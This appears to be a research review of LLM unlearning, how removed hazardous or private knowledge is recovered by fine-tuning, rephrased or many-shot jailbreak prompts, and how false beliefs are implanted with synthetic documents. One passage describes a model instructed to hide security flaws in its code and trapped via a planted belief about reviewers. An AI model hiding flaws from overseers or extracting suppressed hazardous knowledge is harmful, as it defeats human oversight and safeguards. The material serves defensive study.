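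Yoon and colleagues found that a benchmark called BLUR had exaggerated how much better related text is than other text at restoring a model's forgotten knowledge. BLUR passed once through datasets of different sizes, so some of them gave the model more training steps than others. When the researchers used the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

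They propose that similar syntax matters more than a similar topic. To test this they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model fine-tuned on all of them had to unlearn ten authors, and the test was whether it would still supply the full names of those authors. One fine-tuning set contained other facts about the same people, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different people, in nearly the same words as the test questions. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

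1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

By this measure, the second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45 against 0.23). After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the other facts about the same people did not bring back any names, but questions about different people did so after a few steps.

This seems to happen because most of the tokens in an answer like "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is ..." belong to a template that many answers share. Unlearning lowers the probability of the template much more than that of the name. The model stops giving the name largely because it no longer starts the sentence, and any training that restores the sentence also restores the name.

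To remedy this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-domain questions in many forms before unlearning, so that they shared no template for the model to suppress. After 50 steps of unlearning, the same fine-tuning no longer recovered any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it lost less of its other knowledge. It scored an average of 0.31 on the authors it was meant to remember, compared with 0.16 when the questions were not rewritten.

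The experiment is convincing for TOFU, but TOFU suits the explanation unusually well. The model learned all of TOFU's facts through a short fine-tuning in a uniform question-and-answer format, whereas a pretrained model learns virology from papers, news and textbooks. On BLUR's datasets, the similarity scores lie between 0.18 and 0.23, too narrow a range to show whether syntax or topic matters more. A harder test of the remedy would also include fine-tuning on questions as varied as the rewritten ones.

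### Methods that try to resist recovery

Based on their geometric analysis, Xiao and colleagues propose a different remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU). It subtracts the dominant directions from the model's activity before computing the loss, so that unlearning has to work along directions that fine-tuning restores slowly. They tried MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each MLP block away from its original direction. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient rather than the loss.

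For the test, researchers split WMDP's cybersecurity material into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They had the model unlearn both parts, then fine-tuned it on the larger part and asked it questions about the smaller. Since the fine-tuning text contained little that would answer those questions, any knowledge that returned had probably been in the model all along.

| Method | MMLU | Forget domain after unlearning | Forget domain after recovery fine-tuning |
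|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With RMU alone, fine-tuning restored about nine tenths of what the model had lost. With the best combination, it restored less than a fifth, and the model's general knowledge hardly suffered. MCU on its own made little difference, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement with MLP Breaking. By the researchers' rule, longer fine-tuning should recover more, though they argue that noise between examples would prevent a full recovery along the minor directions. The results therefore don't show that the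 knowledge has been removed.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean also points to the strongest fix so far, which is distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the problem is that the old parameters still hold the knowledge, the developer can use the unlearned model as the teacher and train a student from random parameters. The student can then learn only what the teacher still expresses in its outputs.

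The developer doesn't need to sort the text used for distillation. If the unlearned teacher gives nearly uniform probabilities on Korean text, a student trained to match the teacher on that text learns little Korean. Only the original unlearning needs labelled examples, and these came to about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. In several tests the students relearned the forget domain almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

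The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the best teacher had learned to give uniform probabilities on multiplication and division. It got 1.3 per cent of those problems right and 80 per cent of additions and subtractions. An RMU teacher scored 6.8 per cent on the first set and 62 per cent on the second, and its student resisted recovery less well.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

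θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 nothing of it remains. The developer then distils the undamaged teacher into the damaged copy until the copy has recovered 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain domain. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover but takes longer to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly a straight line.

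At its strongest setting, UNDO used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed to retrain a model on filtered data, and matched the retrained model's resistance. This saving may be overstated, because the researchers' plots measure compute in training steps, and every distillation step runs the teacher as well as training the student. By the usual estimate, running a model takes a third as much compute as training it on the same text, so UNDO would need between 80 and 107 per cent of the compute for retraining. The saving in labels also matters less than it seems, because EleutherAI's whole filtering pipeline took under 1 per cent of the compute for training a model.

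Distillation is more attractive to developers who already plan to do it. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. But the evidence is weaker for larger models. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a 2-billion-parameter model and WMDP, the model resisted recovery better than with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining corpus.

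### A practical case: outdated programming interfaces

Programs call the functions in a software library through its application programming interface, or API. When the library's maintainers replace a function, they first mark the old one as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using it before it is removed. A language model trained on older code keeps suggesting the old function. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which 37.4 per cent of the API calls that GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated.

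A developer could correct the code after the model writes it, but that slows the tool down. Editing the model to prefer the official replacement assumes that there is one right answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a program has to check whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of five completions by the same model, one used the deprecated function torch.norm, one used its replacement, and three solved the problem in other ways. Unlearning only has to make the deprecated completion unlikely, and can leave the others unchanged.

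The researchers began with 145 deprecated functions in eight Python libraries and collected real programs in which a model might use them. They sampled five completions for each program and kept the case only if the model produced the deprecated function, to avoid training a model to forget something it would not have written. This filtering left 2,117 to 3,043 cases for each of three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They then checked whether each model avoided the deprecated function in those programs and in new ones, and whether it used the replacement, other solutions and unrelated functions as before.

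Of eight unlearning methods, gradient difference, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent, best balanced forgetting the deprecated functions with preserving other code. Plain gradient ascent suppressed those functions strongly but did more damage to other code, while NPO preserved other code better but forgot less. Gradient difference did better than several later methods designed to improve on gradient ascent, the oldest and simplest approach.

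Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those deprecated earlier. This is probably because the training data contained few examples of the replacement and no warnings about the old function, so the model had few alternatives to the old function. This is a problem because no filter could have caught these functions at the time of pretraining.

Shallow removal is less of a problem here than with weapons, since programmers gain little by recovering a deprecated function. But a company might fine-tune the model on its own older programs, and if Yoon and colleagues are right about syntax, code of the same form could lead the model to use deprecated functions again. It would be sensible to repeat the checks after any such training.

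### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that the word "unlearning" confuses two goals: removal, which ends the influence of certain data on the model, and suppression, which keeps the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one does not achieve the other, and different laws may call for different ones. For example, stopping a model from repeating someone's records does not resolve a complaint that a company used them without consent.

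Removing data also fails to prevent unwanted outputs, because models generalise. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's photographs of Disney parks. A model retrained without a patient's records might infer her illness from the records of similar patients and a few details in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues observe that much of the relevant knowledge about dangerous chemistry follows from an ordinary school course, which nobody wants to remove. This undermines the retraining standard, because someone has to decide which data belong to the forget domain, and even a perfect match with the retrained model is only as good as that decision.

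Lee and colleagues' definition avoids part of the objection because it depends on what anyone can get the model to do, even after fine-tuning, rather than on which documents influenced the model. A model fails if it merely hides the knowledge or has rebuilt it from other data. But the definition doesn't settle where the forget domain should end, and users can still supply the missing information in the prompt of a model that meets it. They can also put a harmless answer to a harmful use, and Bogen and colleagues think no method that changes only the model can prevent that kind of misuse.

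Bogen and colleagues are right that removing data guarantees nothing about a model's outputs, but the objection is weaker for rare technical facts than for famous characters. Mickey Mouse appears in many photographs, while specialised virology appears in few documents. In the filtering experiments, EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to chance on hazardous biology when the questions came without answer options.

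Bogen and colleagues do not conclude that unlearning is useless. They want courts and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and to decide in each case whether removal or suppression is the right aim. A 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court is a precedent for suppression. It required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A company can similarly filter a model's output, but only if it runs the model itself.

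*Open Problems* describes privacy as the most promising use of unlearning, because a deletion request names particular data. It is more doubtful about hazardous knowledge, and warns that removing one dangerous method could lead the model to suggest another. It also doubts that unlearning can correct a model's values, arguing that they emerge from the model's knowledge and capabilities as a whole, so there is no separate piece of knowledge to remove.

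## Testing whether knowledge is gone

A model that fails an exam may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not reveal it. Unlearning often produces the second kind of model, so a reviewer needs tests that can distinguish the two. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, since a model that answers a plain question correctly needs no further testing. Even if a model passes every test, the knowledge may not be gone. EleutherAI notes that its own tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, because a better attempt might extract more knowledge.

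### Direct questions

WMDP-Bio, the usual test of hazard-related biology, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent and requires no knowledge of biology. EleutherAI also gave three large language models the options without the questions, and they scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the test. EleutherAI removed those questions and kept the other 868 as a stricter version.

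It built another version in which the model never sees the options. A program separately computes the probability the model gives each of the four answers, corrects for their length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This can't work for questions that require comparing the options, so this version leaves them out and has 1,076 questions. The table compares EleutherAI's unfiltered model with the one trained using the weak filter.

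| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that models can guess from the options | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| The 1,076 with hidden options | 36.3% | 26.8% |

On the full test, the filtered model seems to have kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. With the answer options hidden, it kept less than a fifth. But hiding the options makes the test harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable open-weight model, drops from 72.4 to 46.3 per cent. A low score is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is gone unless it is compared with an untreated model's score on the same version.

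A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam questions and left the model unfamiliar with their format. To check this, EleutherAI fine-tuned both models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that its keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on the stricter version of the test, so the gap between them remained.

Very small models score near chance on most exams regardless of their training data, so researchers measure their loss instead. Loss can overstate how much a model has forgotten, because deleting part of a network can make the model assign extremely low probabilities to a few relevant words, which raises the loss but is easy to correct. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a simple correction to the model's output probabilities before measuring the loss. They also checked that the higher loss on biology came from many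 tokens rather than a few extreme ones. A test can also miss remaining knowledge if one classifier chooses both the text to remove and the text to test on, because any text it misses is left out of both. *DETER* has this weakness in part of its evaluation, and compensates with text from outside sources.

Even a reliable loss figure is a poor guide to how hard the knowledge is to restore. In one comparison in *DETER*, two 113-million-parameter models had medical losses 0.47 and 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, but they needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover. Passing a direct test proves only that a model does not give the tested answers when asked for them in that way.

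### Rephrased, repeated and follow-up questions

Users word questions differently from benchmarks. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which rephrasing or translating questions brought back a large fraction of the facts that unlearning had suppressed. A reviewer should therefore test each fact with several wordings, and in more than one language if the model is multilingual.

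Repeating a question can also reveal remaining knowledge, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. Rybak and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, with a 1-billion-parameter model that had unlearned a tenth of the authors by SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. Asking a plain question once revealed the answer in 2 per cent of cases. With a fixed adversarial prompt, the model revealed the answer at least once in 18.5 per cent of cases over 10 attempts, and in 45.3 per cent over 1,000. When a second language model wrote and refined such prompts, the figure rose to 60 per cent, but that model had seen the hidden answers, so its prompts may have given some of them away.

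With so many attempts, some answers will be marked correct because of luck or a mistake by the judge, which was also a language model. The reviewer therefore needs to run the same test on a model that never saw the facts, for comparison. Repetition is also useless for questions with four options, because random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in ten tries 94 per cent of the time.

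Scores on follow-up questions need a similar adjustment. Pan and Wang asked unlearned models WMDP-Bio questions, told them when an answer was wrong, and in one version barred them from repeating it. In that version, a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right at first and a third of the rest on the second try, so its score rises to 50 per cent without any knowledge. The score of Llama 3 8B treated with NPO rose from 24.9 to 70.2 per cent. It corrected 60 per cent of its wrong answers on the second try, against 33 per cent for guessing, so it had clearly kept a good deal of biology.

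A chance-level score in the first round can be especially misleading. Three of Pan and Wang's models, made from two different originals, scored exactly 24.90 per cent in that round. This would happen if all three answered every question with the same letter, whatever knowledge they retained. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether they did.

The version treated with RMU did better, with a second-round score of 53.8 per cent, close to guessing. But when Pan and Wang told it that it was wrong without barring its first answer, it chose a different one only 18 per cent of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. Stronger unlearning by gradient ascent or NPO had the same effect, and the models revealed less partly because they stopped responding to corrections. A stable score can therefore reflect a failure to respond to corrections as well as missing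 knowledge, so the reviewer should record how often answers change.

Pan and Wang also held a conversation with each model before asking the test question. They varied whether the conversation was about the forget domain and whether it used multiple-choice questions. Many models treated with gradient ascent or NPO then scored higher. Even an unrelated conversation in a different format raised the scores of models made from Llama. For models made from Zephyr, sharing the test question's format mattered most, and sociology questions with four options could bring back some biology knowledge. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that similar syntax can undo unlearning more readily than a similar topic.

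A model that passes these tests is unlikely to reveal the knowledge in ordinary conversation. This may be enough for a company that controls access to its model and watches for unusual use.

### Harmless fine-tuning

The next test changes the model's parameters without training it on anything about the forget domain. The test is easy to run because the reviewer needs no hazardous text. If the model can then give the correct answers again, it probably had the knowledge all along, because it couldn't have learned the answers from text that doesn't contain them.

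Circuit breaking fails this test. The method trains small add-ons at several layers of a finished model to keep its internal activity the same on ordinary text but change it on forget-domain text. The changed activity should be orthogonal to the original, meaning that it no longer points even partly in the old direction. Later layers then can't easily use the information that earlier layers computed. But the knowledge that produced the original activity may still be there, which would explain why EleutherAI's fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid the method's effect so quickly.

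Reviewers should also test the version people will use. Developers often store parameters with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and Rybak and colleagues cite evidence that this alone can undo unlearning. If the model passes, customers can adapt it for ordinary purposes without accidentally restoring the knowledge.

### Recovery fine-tuning

Recovery fine-tuning uses text from the forget domain, so a rising score may mean that the model is regaining old knowledge or that it is learning the subject for the first time. WMDP's collection of forget-domain papers includes some that were used to write the benchmark's questions, so a model trained on these papers may learn the answers from them.

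Two controls help separate these possibilities. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one part of the subject and tested it on another part that shared little information with the first. Lee and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to the treated model and to one that had never learned the subject. If the treated model learns faster, it had kept something useful.

A model can also relearn slowly because the treatment has made it worse at everything. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues compared a model whose knowledge of biology they had removed with Selective Gradient Masking to models trained on filtered data. They stopped training the filtered models early, when their loss on other subjects matched that of the masked model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model resisted relearning biology no better than a weakly filtered one.

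Many published tests are too short to prove much. EleutherAI lists ten earlier papers that tried to restore biological knowledge by fine-tuning, and four stopped within 20 steps. The settings also matter. *DETER* cites a study in which better settings greatly reduced the durability that earlier work had claimed, so Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that restored each of their models fastest. A pass proves that recovery takes more training than the reviewer used, with the text and settings that the reviewer tried.

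### Open-book questions

All the tests so far measure what knowledge is in the parameters, but a user can also paste a document into the prompt. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 forget-domain papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. In the closed-book test, the prompt contains only the question and its answer options, and the open-book test adds the abstract.

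The filtered models had not learned the subject, but they did well on the open-book test because they could read about it in the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract. The two methods complement each other, because filtering keeps the model from learning the subject and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use information it is given.

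When EleutherAI both fine-tuned the models on forget-domain papers and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, while the abstracts provided the information that filtering had kept out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, so a developer who tests the defences against only one of these attacks at a time will overestimate them.

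EleutherAI adds that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about questions that an abstract answers outright, but it is less reassuring when the user can't understand the paper and wants the model to explain it. A test with only questions whose answers are stated in the text doesn't measure whether the model can explain the paper.

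### Facts that a model can work out

A filter removes texts that state a fact, but the remaining texts may imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, although the prompt contained none of the distances. Models trained on the results of single coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is spread over many training examples and absent from the prompt.

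They also found it unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. Their task was easier in one respect than rebuilding a filtered subject, because every training example was a clue to the same hidden fact. In a web corpus, the clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. But a large model is trained on far more clues, and Maiwald and colleagues' later work on proteins suggests that related material can restore a good part of a filtered ability.

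EleutherAI's filtered models had not worked out many of the answers to WMDP-Bio's questions, or they would have scored higher with the options hidden. But this result covers only models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on fairly little text, and questions that mostly test single facts. A better test would use a harmless proxy domain and questions whose answers follow from two or three facts still in the training data. The reviewer would let the model reason in writing, then search the training data for direct statements of the answers it got right. If the search finds a direct statement, the filter missed it. Otherwise, the model may have worked out the answer, in which case a stricter filter for direct statements would not help.

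### Why recovery budgets disagree

Published figures for how much text it takes to restore a filtered subject differ by a factor of about 3,000. EleutherAI reports resistance to about 300 million tokens of training on the subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with a billion parameters recovered after 100,000. Shilov and colleagues report figures between these two.

| | EleutherAI | Shilov and colleagues | *DETER* |
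|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining and midtraining text | 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia | About 21 billion tokens of educational web pages |
| Forget domain | Hazard-related biology | Biology | Medicine |
| Text for recovery | Scientific papers | Wikipedia articles, half of them on biology | PubMed articles |
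| Measure | Correct answers | Loss on biology articles | Loss on PubMed articles |
| End point | End of the planned run | Unfiltered model's loss | Unfiltered model's loss |
| Document filtering | Over 305 million tokens | 85 million (weak filter), 92 million (strict) | 0.10 million |
| RMU | Not tested | 13 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
| The study's own training method | Document filtering, as above | 92 million | 2.09 million |

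EleutherAI's figure is the length of its run, two passes through the same papers. The models were still resistant when the run ended, so the figure doesn't show how much training it would have taken to overcome that resistance. The other figures show how much training a model needed to reach a chosen loss, so they depend on how far the model was from that loss at the start.

In *DETER*, the filtered billion-parameter model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. Both models had learned from educational web pages, so a little practice with the style and vocabulary of medical articles may have been enough to close the gap. Results on exam questions suggest that fine-tuning taught little else. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a document-filtered model with 521 million parameters until its loss on PubMed matched the unfiltered model's. Its loss on the correct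 answers to medical questions did not recover, going from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's to 1.54 above.

Shilov and colleagues set a much harder target because they tested on the same kind of text that the unfiltered model had learned from. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of their corpus, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million biology tokens to match a model trained on all of it, so the fine-tuning had to teach much of the subject again. Each fine-tuning step contained 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice what the document-filtered model in *DETER* needed in total, so their test could not have detected such a fast recovery.

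Model size does not explain the disagreement. In *DETER*, larger document-filtered models needed slightly less text, with 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at a billion. That trend gives no reason to expect a model seven times larger to need thousands of times as much. The training algorithm has some effect. When Glarou and Jaggi used a different one for both pretraining and recovery, the smallest document-filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million.

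Even the ranking of these figures depends on whether they are measured in tokens or as a share of the original training text. EleutherAI's figure is the largest in tokens, but it is only 0.06 per cent of the text its models had trained on. The share is 2.5 per cent for Shilov and colleagues' strict filter, about 45 times as much, and 0.0005 per cent for document filtering in *DETER*. Neither unit is obviously right, since an attacker pays for tokens and computing time, while a researcher may care more about how the effort compares with learning the subject originally.

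Ratios of recovery budgets within one study are safer, because the models share their data and target, but even these ratios don't carry over to other studies. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model needed 6.5 times as much text to recover the knowledge as their RMU model did. In *DETER*, recovery took longer with RMU than with filtering, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold compute slowdown describes a model before any recovery fine-tuning, so it isn't a recovery budget.

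The figures of 0.10 million and 300 million tokens therefore don't contradict each other. One model needed 0.10 million tokens to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, while another still resisted answering hazard-related questions after 300 million. EleutherAI has published its models, so other researchers could run both tests on the same model to find out how much of the difference comes from the choice of test.

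### A minimum test report

A developer can't replace one of these tests with another. Rybak and colleagues found that neither the usual forgetting scores nor the speed of relearning was a good predictor of what adversarial prompts could recover. A report should include at least the following, with results from repeated runs.

| Test | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Scores with options visible and hidden, without the questions that models can guess from the options | Guessing, and the untreated model |
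| Rephrased and repeated questions | Share of facts revealed, by wording and number of attempts | A model that never saw the facts |
| Follow-up questions | Scores after a correction and after an unrelated conversation, and how often answers change | The untreated model, and guessing adjusted for any barred option |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Scores throughout the run, and for any compressed version | The untreated model after the same training |
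| Recovery fine-tuning | Distinct texts, tokens, steps and settings tried, with curves for both loss and correct answers | The untreated model, and one that never learned the subject |
| Open-book questions | Scores with and without the supplied text, before and after recovery fine-tuning | The untreated model |
| Inferred facts | Correct answers that no remaining document states | A model trained without the clues |
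| Retain domain | Scores on neighbouring and general subjects | The untreated model |

The conclusion should name the measure and the budget. Another laboratory can check the claim "no recovery on questions with hidden options after 300 million tokens of relevant papers," but not the claim "the model does not know virology."

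## Adding facts and beliefs with synthetic documents

Developers also need to add knowledge to models, such as facts about a company's products or about events after the training data ended. Researchers sometimes want a model to learn something false, for instance to see how it behaves when it believes nobody is monitoring it, or to replace hazardous knowledge with harmless nonsense. They could put the claim in the prompt, but models often abandon such a claim when someone disputes it. The alternatives are to edit the model's parameters directly or to train it on synthetic documents that assume the claim is true.

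### Editing single facts

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that treats part of one layer as a lookup table. When the model reads the name of a subject, such as "cake baking", the layer's internal activity is a vector k*, called the key. A matrix W turns the key into an output that carries information about the subject. ROME first finds an output v* that would make the model give the new answer, and then replaces W with

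W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The edit uses the matrix C, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. MEMIT, a successor by the same group, spreads thousands of edits over several layers.

The formula suggests why editing a fact often doesn't change a model's answers about that fact's consequences. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is close to zero unless k resembles k*. A question about how often a bakery must replace its ovens may never produce the key for cake baking, so the model answers as it did before the edit.

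In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a more recent method, AlphaEdit. They broke detailed false stories into single-sentence edits, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F (about 177°C to 232°C). The edited models often learned one aspect of a story but did not combine the pieces into a coherent belief, and they did badly on nearly every test.

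### From a description to a trained model

Training on synthetic documents worked much better. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025) and tested it at Anthropic. Slocum and colleagues built on it. Both studies used the false baking temperature, which illustrates how the procedure works.

The researchers begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F. It includes background, reasons and consequences because a claim alone leaves too much open. For example, if a description said only that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, different documents might disagree about whether a year on Earth would still have the same length.

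A language model then extracts the key facts from the description and lists the kinds of document that might mention each one, such as a textbook or a news article. It comes up with specific ideas for each kind, writes documents for each idea, then criticises and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. The documents cost about 80 dollars per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 16 dollars with a cheaper model.

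They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a fixed tag, whose loss was masked. Without the web pages and the tag, the model too often brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. The training works like pretraining, but starts from a finished assistant and changes only a small LoRA add-on. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method earlier in training to teach motives instead of facts.

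Consistency among the documents matters more than realism. Replacing their invented experts with famous ones, or removing the experts, made no difference to what the model believed. Wang and colleagues discovered the importance of consistency partly by accident. They first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened the belief, then found that the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the description because of a bug. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

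Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the false fact in other contexts. The model usually began to favour the false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

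The procedure also works for true facts. Wang and colleagues trained models on real news about events after the models' knowledge cutoff, and on the same number of tokens of synthetic documents about those events. The models learned about the events roughly equally well from both, so a developer can use the method where little real text exists.

### How to measure an implanted belief

Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed. Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely, to mean behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. They tried to implant twelve false facts, from invented news to the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places, and asked multiple-choice and open-ended questions about each one. In their hardest test, they showed the model the true and false descriptions side by side and asked it to work out which was more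 likely.

Slocum and colleagues extended this to 24 facts and more indirect tests, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, a task that requires choosing a temperature but does not mention the false claim. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or 350°F better.

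Models given the fact in their prompt and models trained on the documents both did well on these tests. The researchers also challenged the models. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim under these challenges, but most of the trained models kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model with details from the invented world.

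*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two approaches. A model was trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each shown after a prompt stating that fact. It then believed prompted facts more firmly than an ordinary model did, but abandoned them after repeated objections more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

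Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and found that this did not consistently reduce its belief in the false facts it had been trained on. In one answer about baking cakes, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. But newer reasoning models typically think for longer and can also look things up. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that regularly encounters outside information may gradually correct its false beliefs.

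Both groups also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. An ordinary probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, whose beliefs did not last when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model, and the test also included 20 facts they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 facts, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising synthetic material.

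| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the belief survive challenge? | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
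| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A probe's ability to detect implanted facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied partly on traces of such differences.

### Facts that did not take hold

The gravity example shows that a model can use a false fact without fully accepting it. After training, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved physics problems with the inverse cube law, but when Wang and colleagues showed it both descriptions, it recognised that the law was wrong. Testing with physics problems alone would have suggested that the training had succeeded. In the comparison of descriptions, belief was strongest for events after the cutoff, weaker for earlier events and weakest for obvious errors.

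A developer can partly predict such failures. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. That probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of their tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted the results less well.

Using more distinct documents helps with implausible facts. Cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000, and repeating them to keep the amount of training the same, did not reduce belief in plausible facts. But belief in the implausible claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

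Wang and colleagues had used that claim as a trap for a model they had instructed to hide security flaws in its code. Training on the false claim led the model to mark some of its code with such comments, which an overseer could search for, even though it identified the claim as false when asked to consider it. The experiment shows that a weak belief can be enough for some purposes, but not that training was necessary, since putting the claim in the prompt also worked.

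### False biology as a safeguard

Implanting falsehoods could also protect against misuse, because someone who gets past a model's refusals would receive wrong information. Wang and colleagues taught a model false information about four dangerous topics. When they overcame its refusals with a prompt containing 400 example exchanges, it almost always gave the false information. In a separate test of other implanted facts, fine-tuning on mathematics did not weaken the beliefs, whereas harmless fine-tuning often reverses ordinary unlearning. They did not test whether fine-tuning on accurate text would restore the true knowledge.

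EleutherAI tried a similar idea on a larger scale, training models on false biology documents to strengthen its filter. It found no convincing benefit, and the models' scores on hazard-related biology often rose.

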